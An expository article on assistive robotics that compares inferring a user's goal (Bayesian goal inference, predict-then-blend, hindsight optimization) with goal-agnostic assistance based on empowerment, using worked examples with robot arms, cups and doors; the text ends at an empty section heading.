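# Inferring a person's goal versus helping without knowing it: shared autonomy and empowerment compared

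## The problem of helping someone whose goal is unknown

Shared autonomy is an arrangement in which a person and an automatic system act together towards the person's goal, often by jointly controlling one machine. Much of the research concerns teleoperation, the control of a robot from a distance. In direct teleoperation the person has no assistance, and each push of the joystick moves the arm. This is slow and tiring, and because a two-axis joystick cannot control all of an arm's joints at once, some movements are barely possible by hand. An automatic system that adds part of the motion can shorten the work a good deal. But the added motion has to lead where the person wants to go, and in most settings nobody has told the system where that is.

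Suppose a person who cannot lift a fork uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a plate with eight bites of food. The person wants one of them, say a strawberry on the left. The arm can locate all eight bites with its cameras and spear any of them unaided, so the only information it lacks is which bite the person wants.

The same difficulty arises when the person and the robot do not share a machine, for example when a robot operates the doors in a building and a person walks from room to room. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) describes a case with four doors, A to D, in which the person is heading for C but the robot infers that the goal is B and opens the wrong door.

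### States, costs and a hidden goal

The same terms apply to both cases. The state describes everything about the situation at one moment that affects what can happen next, such as the position of the fork and the bites, or the person's location and which doors are open. An action changes the state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. Every action has a cost in time, distance or effort, and the cost-to-go is the expected remaining cost of reaching a goal from the present state. If a fork moves at 5 centimetres a second and is 20 centimetres from the strawberry, the cost-to-go for the strawberry is four seconds. Each of the other seven bites has its own cost-to-go.

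If the assistant knew the person's goal, it could choose the actions that reduce the cost-to-go fastest. Without the goal, the problem is only partly observed. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) defines the full state as the robot's physical state paired with the person's goal. Sensors measure the physical state but not the goal.

The person's actions are evidence about their goal. To use this evidence, the assistant needs a goal set, which is the list of goals it considers possible, and a user model, which is an assumption about how likely a person with a given goal is to take each action. The assistant's belief is its probability distribution over the goal set. Goal inference means using Bayes' rule to update this belief as the person acts. The assistant multiplies each goal's probability by the probability that a person with that goal would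 have taken the observed action, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose four bites lie to the left of the fork and four to the right, and the person's hand is unsteady. The user model gives a leftward push probability 0.75 if the wanted bite is on the left and 0.25 if it is on the right. Each bite starts with a probability of 0.125 of being the wanted one. One leftward push raises this to 0.1875 for each left-hand bite and lowers it to 0.0625 for each right-hand bite. A second push changes these to 0.225 and 0.025. The probability that the wanted bite is on the left is now 0.9, but no single bite has a probability above 0.225.

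Finding the best sequence of assistive actions under such a belief is very hard in general. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a perfectly predictable effect, so it is thought to have no efficient general solution. Their proof depends on contrived cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Real people's actions usually reveal more, and practical assistants rely on this to find approximate solutions.

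### Counting what actions reveal

How much an action gives away is a measurable quantity. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of 8 equally likely goals takes 3 bits: left or right half of the plate, then front or back, then which of the last two. In general, N equally likely goals take log₂ N bits. When some goals are likelier than others the uncertainty is smaller, and the formula for it, called entropy, is

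H = Σ p(g) log₂(1/p(g)),

summed over the goals g in the goal set.

Mutual information is the average number of bits of information that one variable gives about another. For a goal G and an observed action U, it is the entropy of G before the observation minus the average entropy left afterwards. With a perfectly steady hand, a push to the left or right would rule out half the plate and so carry 1 bit about the wanted bite. With the unsteady hand above, it carries about 0.19 bits. Since the push depends only on which side the bite is on, no number of such pushes could supply more than 1 of the 3 bits. The person would have to do something else, such as pushing forward, before the belief could single out the strawberry.

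In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) apply the same measure to a whole interaction by taking the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. For N equally likely goals, this is at most log₂ N bits, however rich the surroundings, and it is zero when the person behaves the same way whatever the goal.

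In one model that Fern and colleagues analyse, the entropy of the goal distribution, in bits, also limits the expected number of mistakes. The assistant opens a door before each of the person's moves, choosing the door that suits the goals with the largest total probability among those still consistent with the person's earlier moves. If the person takes a different door, only the goals that suit that door remain, and their total probability was no larger than that of the goals the opened door suited. Each mistake therefore eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, for example, the assistant opens at most three wrong doors.

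Fern and colleagues also tested the idea with people, who fetched objects on a grid of 49 squares separated by doors. The assistant reduced the number of actions they took by a little over half. An assistant that opened doors at random would have reduced it by about a quarter, and one that was given the goal would have reduced it by 78 per cent.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true goal must be on the list of possible goals, the person must always take a helpful door when one is open, and a wrong door must leave the person no worse off than they would be without an assistant. A robot arm that pulls the fork towards the carrot while the person pushes towards the strawberry violates the last assumption.

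### Predict-then-blend

Since about 2013, the standard method for robot arms has come from *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013). The method, which Javdani and colleagues call predict-then-blend, picks the single most likely goal and mixes in help toward it once confidence is high enough.

Prediction comes first. The version that Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) set out in *Assistive Teleoperation* scores each goal by the detour the person would have made if that were the goal. Add the cost of the path so far to the cost of the best way onward, subtract the cost of the best path from the start, and call the result the detour d(G). Then

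P(G | path) ∝ P(G) · exp(−d(G)).

A goal straight ahead has a detour of zero and keeps its full weight, while a goal with a detour of 2 units keeps about 14 per cent.

Next the method computes a confidence and converts it into a number α between 0 and 1 by means of an arbitration function. The robot then executes

(1 − α)U + αP,

where U is the person's command and P is the command that would take the arm to the predicted goal. With α = 0 this is direct teleoperation, and with α = 1 the robot acts alone. The confidence can be very simple. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa used c = max(0, 1 − d/D), with d here the distance to the predicted target and D a fixed range, so that confidence rises as the hand gets closer.

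Choosing the arbitration function is harder. The same study compared a timid function, which raised α with confidence but never took control away from the person, with an aggressive one, which handed control to the robot as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Eight students reached for the farther of two objects, and the experimenters decided in advance whether the robot would head for the right one. Trials with the wrong target took 30 seconds longer on average, and the aggressive mode did the most harm in those trials. On hard reaches with the right target, the aggressive mode was faster for every participant. The timid mode did better overall, but the robot was wrong half the time by design, and a better predictor would shift that average. After watching the robot go wrong, participants said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode.

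Blending remains common, but α is now set using better signals. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) divide the entropy of the belief by its maximum, log N, and use the result as the weight on following the operator. With a uniform belief over their six objects, the operator has full control, and as the belief concentrates, the robot takes over. Among 20 participants, this cut retrieval time by at least 61 per cent compared with two methods that set the robot's authority by distance. However, the formula behaves oddly when the belief splits evenly between two of the six objects. The entropy is then 1 bit out of a possible 2.58, so the robot already holds about 61 per cent of the weight. Because the robot's part of the cost is a sum of squared distances, that weight pulls the arm to a point midway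 between the two objects.

Being certain of the goal also doesn't guarantee useful help. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, had 12 people stack and place objects with a learned robot policy, half the time under conditions outside its training data. When confidence in the person's intent alone determined the robot's share of control, people succeeded in 44 per cent of trials, against 83 per cent with no help. Taking the robot's own reliability into account as well raised success to 92 per cent. Every participant did the unassisted trials first, so practice should have favoured the assisted ones, which makes the 44 per cent look even worse.

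### Two answers

After the two pushes to the left, no bite has a probability above 23 per cent, so predict-then-blend with a cautious arbitration function gives no help, although moving left is very probably right. One answer is to keep inferring the goal without choosing a single one. Hindsight optimization does this by taking the action with the lowest average cost-to-go under its belief about the goal, as if the goal were about to be revealed.

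The other approach is goal-agnostic assistance, which uses neither a goal set nor a belief over goals. Its main form, which Du and colleagues proposed for assistants in 2020, increases the person's empowerment. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the person's actions could carry into future states. In their building example, the robot opens doors B and C. It ignores A, which is too small for the person to get through, and D, which leads to the same place as C. The person then walks to C without the robot having to guess their goal.

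Both approaches can be stated in terms of mutual information, between actions and goals for goal inference and between actions and future states for empowerment. They require different things from the designer and help in different ways. An assistant that doesn't know which of two doors a person wants can easily open both. It is less clear how a robot arm could help someone eat without knowing which of the eight bites on the plate they want. Perhaps it could keep the fork within easy reach of all eight, but a goal-agnostic objective would give it no reason to spear the strawberry.

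### Three conditions that strain goal inference

The case for leaving the goal out rests on the claim that inference breaks down in ordinary circumstances, and three of these need separating.

**The goal set is too large.** The list includes every goal the person might have, but it is so long that the person's actions do not tell the goals apart in time. Going from 8 goals to 1,024 adds only 7 bits, which under the assumptions of Fern and colleagues means at most 7 more wrong doors. The larger set does harm when those assumptions fail, either because a wrong move can block the person's way or because many goals lie so close together that the same input serves all of them.

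The set of goals a person might have is potentially infinite, so nobody can list them all in advance. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, give the example of someone making a snack with a robot arm, who may want to open the oven, pour coffee or clean a plate. Once the arm holds a sponge, cleaning the plate becomes a likely next step and pouring coffee much less likely. The assistant works from a short list of plausible goals, which it has to revise as the task goes on. Inferring the goal helps only while the person's actual goal is on the current list.

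**The model omits the person's goal or behaviour.** A goal set is misspecified when it does not contain the person's true goal. If the listed goals are the eight bites of food on a plate and the person wants the napkin, Bayes' rule still makes the probabilities of the bites add up to one, and the bite nearest the napkin can end up with most of the probability. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, point out that assistance then hinders the person by pulling towards something they do not want. Even when the list includes the true goal, the model of how the person acts can be wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that some of their users steered straight for the object while others moved along one axis at a time. A predictor that assumes direct paths treats a sideways first move as evidence that the person is heading for something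 else.

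## Hindsight optimization: acting on a probability distribution over goals

An assistant's inferences therefore depend heavily on its user model. Hindsight optimization can work with any predictor, but Javdani and colleagues chose one that ties the probability of each input to a cost, so that the robot can work to lower the same cost the person is trying to keep low.

In a simple example, a gripper starts at (0, 0), with cups at (−3, 10) and (3, 10). The person wants one of the cups, but the robot has no idea at first which one. Each step moves the gripper one unit and costs 1, so the cost-to-go for a cup is its distance from the gripper, initially 10.44 for both.

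### From costs to a belief

The user model comes from maximum-entropy inverse optimal control, a technique that Brian Ziebart and others had used to predict where pedestrians would walk. It assumes that the person roughly minimises some cost for their goal, and that a whole sequence of inputs becomes exponentially less likely as its total cost rises:

p(sequence | g) ∝ exp(−C_g(sequence)).

Every extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. The robot has only seen a single push, though, so it has to add up all the ways the person might carry on afterwards. There are far too many to list, but costs accumulate step by step, so a recursion that works backwards from the end gives the same total:

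Q_g(x, u) = C_g(x, u) + V_g(x′)

V_g(x) = softmin over u of Q_g(x, u), where softmin f = −log Σ exp(−f).

Here x is the state of the robot, u is the person's input, and x′ is the state that u would lead to without any assistance. Q_g(x, u) is the cost-to-go for goal g if the person gives input u now, and V_g(x) is the cost-to-go before they have chosen. The soft minimum lies close to the ordinary minimum when one input is much cheaper than the rest, and drops below it when several are about equally cheap. The probability of an input is then

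p(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u)).

These probabilities add up to one because V_g is defined as a soft minimum. In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues replaced the soft cost-to-go with the ordinary one, an approximation they took from Dragan and Srinivasa.

Suppose the person in the example pushes right at the start. The push has a cost of 1 and leaves the gripper 10.20 from the right-hand cup and 10.77 from the left-hand cup. The difference is 0.57, so the push is e^0.57, or about 1.8, times as likely if the person wants the right-hand cup as if they want the left-hand one. At (0, 10), level with the cups, the same push leaves distances of 2 and 4, so it is 7.4 times as likely if they want the right-hand cup. A push straight ahead from anywhere on the centre line is equally likely for both cups, so it gives no information about the goal.

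Bayes' rule multiplies these probabilities over all the inputs so far:

b(g) ∝ p(g) · p(u₁ | x₁, g) · p(u₂ | x₂, g) · …

If the two cups start out equally likely, one push to the right raises the probability of the right-hand cup to 64 per cent at (0, 0) and to 88 per cent at (0, 10). *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses this update, with a penalty for effort and a parameter for how reliably the person picks the best input.

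### Why the robot's own motion is not evidence

The product contains the probability of each input but no term for where the robot went. Many predictors take the shortcut of using only the arm's starting and current positions, as the detour formula in predict-then-blend does. That works if the person caused all the motion, but it becomes inaccurate once the robot adds its own.

Suppose the robot drifts halfway to the right-hand cup, to (1.5, 5), while the person's hand is off the joystick. Passing through that point adds no distance to the trip to the right-hand cup and 1.5 units to the trip to the left-hand one. Starting from even odds, the detour formula gives the right-hand cup a probability of 82 per cent, although the person has done nothing. This higher probability makes the robot move further to the right, which raises the probability again.

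Javdani and colleagues break this loop by using only the person's inputs as evidence about the goal. The robot's motion still changes x, the place from which the person pushes, so it affects what a later push indicates about the goal. But in one trial they plot, the arm moves by itself to the spot with the lowest average cost, and the probabilities of the objects don't change.

Even when the formula leaves out the robot's motion, that motion can still affect the estimate by influencing the person. In *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, Aronson and Admoni added eye gaze as a second source of evidence and found that feedback loops made the assistance arbitrarily bad in some cases. This may have happened because people often watch the arm while they steer it.

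### The exact problem

With a belief in hand, the robot has to choose a movement. The best choice would allow for everything that could follow, including what the person's later inputs will reveal:

V(x, b) = min over a of [ Σ b(g) C_g(x, a) + E V(x′, b′) ].

Here a is the robot's action, the sum runs over the goal set, and E is an average over the person's possible next inputs. For each possible input, Bayes' rule updates the belief b to b′. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model for sequential decisions when part of the state is hidden. Fern and colleagues had already described assistance this way, with the person's goal as the hidden part.

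The b′ term makes the problem hard because the robot needs a value for every belief it might come to hold, and each possible input leads to a different belief. With only ten possible inputs, twenty steps produce 10²⁰ histories. A robot that updates its command 50 times a second takes twenty steps in less than half a second.

When every action has a predictable effect, general POMDPs drop to NP-complete, a class that most researchers think is easier, but assistance remains PSPACE-complete. Fern and Tadepalli explain in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that this is because all the randomness of a general POMDP can reappear in the person's behavior.

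Approximate solvers exist, but those able to handle continuous movements were too slow to be much use with a joystick, needing several seconds to pick one action (Javdani, 2017, *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*).

### Swapping the minimum and the average

Let π be any strategy for the robot. It can react to the person's inputs but cannot depend directly on the goal. Let J_g(π) be the expected cost of following it when the goal is g. The exact problem is to find

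min over π of Σ b(g) J_g(π).

Hindsight optimization swaps the two operations:

Σ b(g) [ min over π of J_g(π) ].

The exact problem requires a single strategy for all goals, while the swapped version uses the best strategy for each one. For any goal, the cost of its best strategy is no higher than the cost of any shared strategy, and this remains true after averaging over the goals. The swapped quantity is therefore a lower bound on the true cost. It equals the expected cost if the person were about to announce the goal.

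The robot still has to make one move before the imagined announcement, and that move has to be the same for all goals. Hence the rule

Q(b, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, a),

where Q_g(x, a) is now the cost-to-go for goal g if the robot takes action a and then heads for g in the best possible way. The robot takes the action with the lowest average. At the next moment the person has usually not announced anything, so the robot updates its belief and repeats the calculation. In the planning literature the same approximation goes by the name QMDP.

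The problem now splits into one planning problem per goal, each with a known destination. Adding a goal adds one term to the sum over goals.

The rule also applies when the person and the robot are not moving the same machine. In an experiment Javdani describes, a person wraps one gift box while a robot has to stamp a different one. If the person reaches towards the green and white boxes, the robot cannot yet tell which of the two they will take, but it can already start towards one of the others.

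### The two cups, step by step

When the robot is at (0, 0) and considers the two cups equally likely, its average distance to them is 10.44. One step forward, to (0, 1), reduces the average to 9.49. One step sideways raises it slightly, to 10.48, because the robot moves away from one cup by more than it moves toward the other. A step aimed directly at the right-hand cup gives 9.53, slightly worse than a step forward. So the robot moves forward before the person has given it any reason to prefer either cup. A predict-then-blend system would wait here because its confidence is zero.

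The robot continues up the centre line to (0, 10), where both cups are 3 away. A step to the right leaves distances of 2 and 4, which still average 3. A step forward or back makes both distances 3.16. No step lowers the average, so the robot stays there until the belief shifts.

If the belief moves to 80/20 in favour of the right-hand cup, the average distance is still 3 at the present position, but a step to the right reduces it to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4. From this position, the saving from a step towards the likelier cup is always the larger probability minus the smaller one, here 0.6, so it grows steadily from 0 at 50/50 to 1 at 100/0. A blending method that used the same measure of confidence would do the same. Javdani and colleagues note that hindsight optimization behaves like blending when the goals lie in opposite directions, but differs when one movement serves several goals at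 once.

Because cost-to-go is plain distance, its average at 80/20 is lowest at the likelier cup. If cost-to-go were the square of the distance, the average would be lowest at (1.8, 10), on bare table between the cups.

### How much the shortcut can cost

The lower bound at the start is 10.44, the cost if the person reveals the goal at once. The total rises to 10.83 if the gripper goes five steps up the centre line before the robot learns the goal, and to 13 if it goes all ten. The approximation is therefore good when the inputs distinguish the goals early, and it gets worse the longer they don't.

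*Recognition, Prediction, and Planning for Assisted Teleoperation of Freeform Tasks* (Hauser, 2012) had already described a system for steering a robot arm with a computer mouse that plans for the whole distribution over goals. It assumed that no further information would arrive, the opposite of what hindsight optimization assumes. The system planned the movement with the lowest expected cost under its current belief, carried out part of it, updated the belief and planned again. To keep the calculation fast, Hauser used squared distance as the cost, whereas Javdani and colleagues allow any cost for which they can compute a cost-to-go.

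For the same costs, a planner that assumes it will learn nothing more overestimates what the task will take, and one that assumes it is about to learn everything underestimates it. In the cup example, a plan fixed in advance goes to one cup and then, half the time, travels six more units to the other, for an average of 13.44. The true optimum is between 10.44 and 13.44, depending on how much the person's inputs reveal and when.

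A stronger guarantee holds for a narrower class of problems, in which the assistant offers one helper action before each of the person's moves, as in the door-opening task. The greedy rule for choosing doors, which makes an expected number of mistakes limited by the entropy of the goal distribution, works throughout this class. Finding the optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete when outcomes are random.

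No assistant could guarantee much better results than the greedy one. Fern and Tadepalli construct a case in which the person walks down a branching tree with a different goal at the end of every branch, so the assistant has only an even chance of guessing each step correctly. With eight goals, any assistant makes at least 1.5 mistakes on average in this case, half the greedy rule's maximum of three.

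Hindsight optimization is almost the same as the greedy rule in these problems. A helper action affects only the next move, so the cost of everything after that move is the same whichever action the assistant offers. The action with the lowest average cost is therefore the one that suits the goals with the largest total probability. The one difference is that Fern and Tadepalli weight the surviving goals by their starting probabilities, while hindsight optimization uses the updated ones. Their proof covers only the starting probabilities.

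### From an average cost to a joystick command

Using the rule to control an arm still requires the cost-to-go for each goal and a way to account for the person's current command.

Javdani and colleagues consider two ways to compute the cost-to-go. One is to predict the person's future inputs with the user model and plan for both of them acting together, which would require a heavy learning computation for every goal. The other, which they call "robot takes over" and use in their experiments, is to assume that the person will stop giving input and the robot will finish the task alone. This assumption is false, but it reduces the cost-to-go to a short formula, such as the cost of moving straight to the target at a fixed speed. It also removes the user model from the planning, so an error in the model can distort the belief but not the cost-to-go. With this simplification, Javdani's system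 runs at 50 updates a second.

The cost in their experiments is constant when the hand is more than a distance δ from the target, and within δ it falls linearly to zero at the target. At a fixed speed, the cost-to-go grows with the square of distance within δ and linearly beyond it. An object more than δ away therefore pulls the hand with a strength that depends only on the object's probability, and within δ the pull weakens as the hand gets closer. At 80/20, if nobody touches the joystick and δ is small compared with the gap between the cups, the two pulls balance when the hand is a quarter of δ from the likelier cup. The hand stays there until another push on the joystick changes the belief.

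For the person's present command, Javdani and colleagues add a penalty to the robot's cost, (a − D(u))², where D(u) is the movement that the input would produce in direct teleoperation. The robot pays for departing from what the person asked for. Searching through all possible movements for the lowest total would be slow, so they approximate the cost-to-go near the present position by its slope. Minimising the sum then gives

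a = D(u) − ½ Σ b(g) ∇V_g(x),

where ∇V_g(x) points in the direction in which the cost-to-go for goal g rises fastest. In words, the arm makes the person's own movement plus a push towards lower average cost. Predict-then-blend scales the person's command down by 1 − α to make room for the robot's, whereas here the command goes through whole and the robot's part comes on top. A person can still find the robot in their way, because the added push may point somewhere they don't want to go.

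### Several ways to grasp one cup

A robot arm can pick up a cup by the rim, by the handle or from either side. Javdani and colleagues call each of these grasp poses a target, and they define a goal as a set of targets, any of which would satisfy the person. In one of their illustrations, a ball has 16 targets. Treating each pose as a separate goal would split the probability of that one goal among 16, even though the person doesn't care which pose the arm uses.

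For assistance, the cost-to-go of the goal is that of its cheapest target:

V_g(x) = min over κ of V_κ(x),

with κ running over the targets. Javdani and colleagues prove that this is exact when the robot's movements have predictable effects. If the robot sets off for the cheapest target, nothing can happen on the way to make it regret the choice, so planning for the whole set costs no more than planning for the best member.

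For prediction, the soft minimum takes the place of the minimum:

V_g(x) = softmin over κ of V_κ(x).

To assist, the robot uses the minimum cost over the cup's grasp poses because it needs only one, but prediction uses a soft minimum because the person may be heading for any of them. For two poses with costs of 3 and 4, the minimum is 3 and the soft minimum is 2.69, which is lower because the second pose gives the person another way to succeed. An object does not become a likelier goal just because it has more poses. Sixteen nearly identical poses lower both V_g(x) and Q_g(x, u) by log 16, and the probability of an input depends only on their difference.

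The person's inputs can also determine the pose along with the object. In the trial that Javdani and colleagues plot, the person pushes forward and then left, the probability concentrates on one object, and the hand starts turning to grasp it without any command to turn.

### Assumptions about the person

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists what the robot must know in advance: the set of candidate goals, the person's policy for each, and how the world responds to actions. A designer has to supply all three, and the paper proposes an alternative that relaxes these requirements. Javdani and colleagues' version also requires a discrete list of goals, although Hauser's predictor had handled continuous quantities, such as a target position anywhere in the workspace.

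The method assumes that the person has one fixed goal. Bayes' rule gives the first input as much weight as the latest, so a person who changes their mind has to give enough new evidence to outweigh all their earlier inputs. The goal also has to be in the goal set, because a goal that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the person does.

The user model also assumes that the person gives input throughout and does not adapt to the robot. It computes the cost of each push as though the arm were under direct teleoperation, with no assistance. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge this, and some people in their study changed their strategy once they noticed the help. For example, someone who has learned that the arm moves by itself might wait at (0, 10) to see which cup it will pick, but the arm stays still until it receives a push, so neither moves.

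Instead of making this assumption, Javdani's later work learns from data how people behave while receiving assistance. It then recomputes the assistance with the learned model and repeats the process, because the new assistance changes how people behave.

### The objection that it never asks

Hindsight optimization assumes that the assistant will learn the goal at the next moment, so it never chooses a movement in order to learn from the person's reaction, even if the movement would take little effort and the information would be useful.

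The two cups show how this can be a drawback. Suppose the person works one axis at a time and pushes straight ahead first. The robot learns nothing on the way up, and the trip takes 13 steps when 10.44 would have been enough. If the robot had veered towards the right-hand cup on its first step, the average distance would have been only 0.04 higher than after a step straight ahead. A person who wanted the other cup might well have pushed back, and the robot could have learned most of what it needed to know from that one push. Hindsight optimization counts the extra 0.04 but not the information the robot would gain from the push.

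Javdani and colleagues reply that the robot will get information about the goal anyway, because the person is steering all the time. They also say that in other areas of robotics QMDP has done about as well as planners that seek information, and that people would find it frustrating if the robot treated them as an oracle. For example, a robot that pushed the wrong way to see how the person reacted would be annoying to use.

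Aronson and Admoni give a stronger argument for the first reply. They take two goals, a finite set of actions and a person who follows the user model above, and ask how much the assistance loses compared with a robot that has been told the goal. Let R be the smallest loss that any wrong action would cause. With four possible actions, the chance that the person gives a wrong input is at most 3/(3 + e^R), which is 29 per cent when R is 2 and 2 per cent when R is 5. People who act nearly optimally therefore give the clearest evidence when wrong actions would cause large losses. Because the chance of a misleading input shrinks exponentially as R grows, the expected loss goes to zero as long as the worst possible loss grows more slowly than e^R.

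The proof fails when the interface prevents the person from giving the right input. For instance, a two-axis joystick may control a gripper in three modes: one for left-right and forward-back, one for height and one rotation, and one for the other two rotations. If the best movement mixes several modes, the person can perform only part of it at a time, and that part may be the same for every goal. Aronson and Admoni stress that the system causes this problem, however skilled the person is. They propose using eye gaze, which can reveal the goal while the joystick input is still ambiguous.

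Others change what the robot does. *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy* (2019) has the robot balance progress on the task against moving to places where the person's next input will be informative. Gopinath (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, leaves the movement to the person and has the system choose the control mode in which their motion will best distinguish between the possible goals. In a pilot with eight people, this reduced button presses and helped more when the interface was more limited, which fits Aronson and Admoni's analysis.

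In Liu and colleagues' method, the robot's movements show the person which goal it has inferred. The robot scores each movement by how much likelier it would be from someone heading for that goal than from someone heading for the most easily confused alternative. In the cup example, if the right-hand cup is the inferred goal, a first step straight ahead scores 0, a step aimed at the cup scores 0.18 and a step sideways scores 0.57, so the path bends outwards early. A person who sees this can let go of the joystick or correct the robot at once. But the robot acts only for the likeliest goal, so it gives up steps that would help with both cups while both are still likely goals.

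## Empowerment: increasing what a person can do without naming a goal

Every method in the last section starts from a list of goals and a model of how people pursue them. An assistant that uses empowerment instead estimates how many different outcomes the person could bring about from their current situation and acts to increase that number.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for one quantity that could guide any animal or robot without a particular task, and were not yet concerned with assistants. Their examples were the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Each is worth having because it increases the range of things the organism can do next. Counting the available actions doesn't measure this range, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results.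 They therefore used a tool from communication theory to measure the results instead.

### The definition

The tool is channel capacity, the most information that a sender can reliably get through a communication channel. Here the sender is the person, the message is a sequence of n actions, and the received signal is the state of the world when the sequence ends. The mutual information between the two depends on the person's habits. If they always do the same thing it is zero, however free they are to do something else. Empowerment takes the largest value that any way of choosing could produce:

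E(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ | s).

Here s is the present state, Sₙ is the state after n actions, and p assigns a probability to each possible sequence of n actions. No one has to act according to the maximizing distribution, which is used only to score s. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff, which might value being able to jump even if it never does.

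Here the mutual information is H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ | A), the entropy of the final state minus what remains of it once the actions are known. When every sequence has exactly one result, the second term is zero. The first is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, empowerment in a perfectly predictable world is therefore

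E(s) = log₂(number of states reachable in n actions).

### Two steps on a grid

Suppose a person on a grid can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put at each step. Walls and blocks stop them. The horizon is two steps, and the state is only the person's position.

In open space there are 25 possible sequences, but many end in the same place. The person can finish on the starting cell, any of its four neighbours or any of the eight cells two steps away, which makes 13 cells. The maximum is 3.70 bits, reached when the person chooses sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely. Picking sequences at random would give 3.54 bits, because five of the 25 return to the start and only one leads to each of the four farthest cells.

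| Where the person is | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open space | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| A corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| A corner, with blocks on both neighbouring cells | 1 | 0 bits |
| The same corner, with one block out of the way | 4 | 2 bits |

A robot that can push the blocks and acts to raise the person's empowerment would free the person from the corner. If it pushes one block a single cell, the block still occupies a cell the person could otherwise reach in two steps, so the count is 3 and the empowerment is 1.58 bits. A second push moves the block out of range and raises the empowerment to the 2 bits in the table. Clearing the other block as well adds only 0.58 bits.

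The robot doesn't need to know where the person is going, but it also has no basis for choosing which block to clear. If it clears the right-hand one and the person wants to reach the cell two steps up, they have to go around, which takes four steps instead of two.

### Options that the person can rely on

Counting reachable states measures empowerment correctly only when actions have predictable effects. Suppose a powered wheelchair is at a fork with a room on each side, and it turns the wrong way a quarter of the time. The person can end up in either room, so counting reachable rooms gives 1 bit. The true empowerment is 0.19 bits, because the room they reach is only weak evidence of the turn they chose. The calculation is the same as for the unsteady hand on the joystick. Repairing the steering would raise the person's empowerment more than fivefold, even though they could still reach only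 the same two rooms.

### Why opening every door adds nothing

In Du and colleagues' four-door building, counting the outcomes a person can reach shows how much each door adds to their empowerment. With every door shut, the person can only stay where they are, which is one outcome, or 0 bits. Opening door B gives them two outcomes, or 1 bit, and opening C as well gives them three, or 1.58 bits. Also opening A and D adds no outcomes, because A is too small for the person to fit through and D leads to the same place as C.

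Opening extra doors doesn't lower empowerment, so empowerment alone gives the robot no reason to leave A and D shut. A small penalty for each door it moves would give it a reason. Because empowerment is measured on a logarithmic scale, each new option adds less than the one before. A second place to go adds one bit and a thirteenth adds 0.12 bits, so the help is worth most to someone who is nearly trapped.

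Whether two outcomes are different depends on what the designer includes in the state. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right, which has the same result unless the state includes the feeling in the hands as well as the visible page. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment over the whole path the person takes, and they allow each action to depend on what has happened so far. On the open grid, all 25 two-step paths would then count as different outcomes, giving 4.64 bits. In the building, door D would add to the total if the state recorded which doorway the person went through.

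In a second paper from 2005, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. They place an agent on an open grid with a box and measure its empowerment over five steps. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A box that cannot move blocks some paths, which lowers empowerment near it slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and the state includes the box's position, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 combinations of agent and box positions. If the state leaves out the pushable box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A robot that served a person's empowerment and counted box positions would have a reason to keep pushable boxes near the person, even if the person had no use for them.

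### From one's own options to someone else's

For about ten years, researchers mostly used the measure for agents that acted on their own behalf. An agent that maximises its own empowerment will balance a pendulum upright without being told to, because it has the most control in that position. Salge and Polani proposed that a robot should act to maximise the empowerment of the person beside it. They credit the core of the idea to a 2014 workshop paper they wrote with Cornelius Glackin. They wanted a rule that serves some of the purpose of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may not harm a person or let one come to harm, without the robot having to understand the word "harm". An injury that leaves the person unable to act reduces their empowerment to zero.

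In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but does not affect the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right next to the person and gets in their way. Blocking the laser raises the person's empowerment only while the person is close enough to pass it within the horizon.

When the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference to the person, so it has no incentive to come closer. Salge and Polani therefore add a second quantity, transfer empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions could affect what the robot senses. A robot that maximises it stays where the person can influence it and reacts to them consistently, so the person could learn to direct it through their movements. These were simulations meant to demonstrate a principle, with no human participants.

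### Assistance via Empowerment

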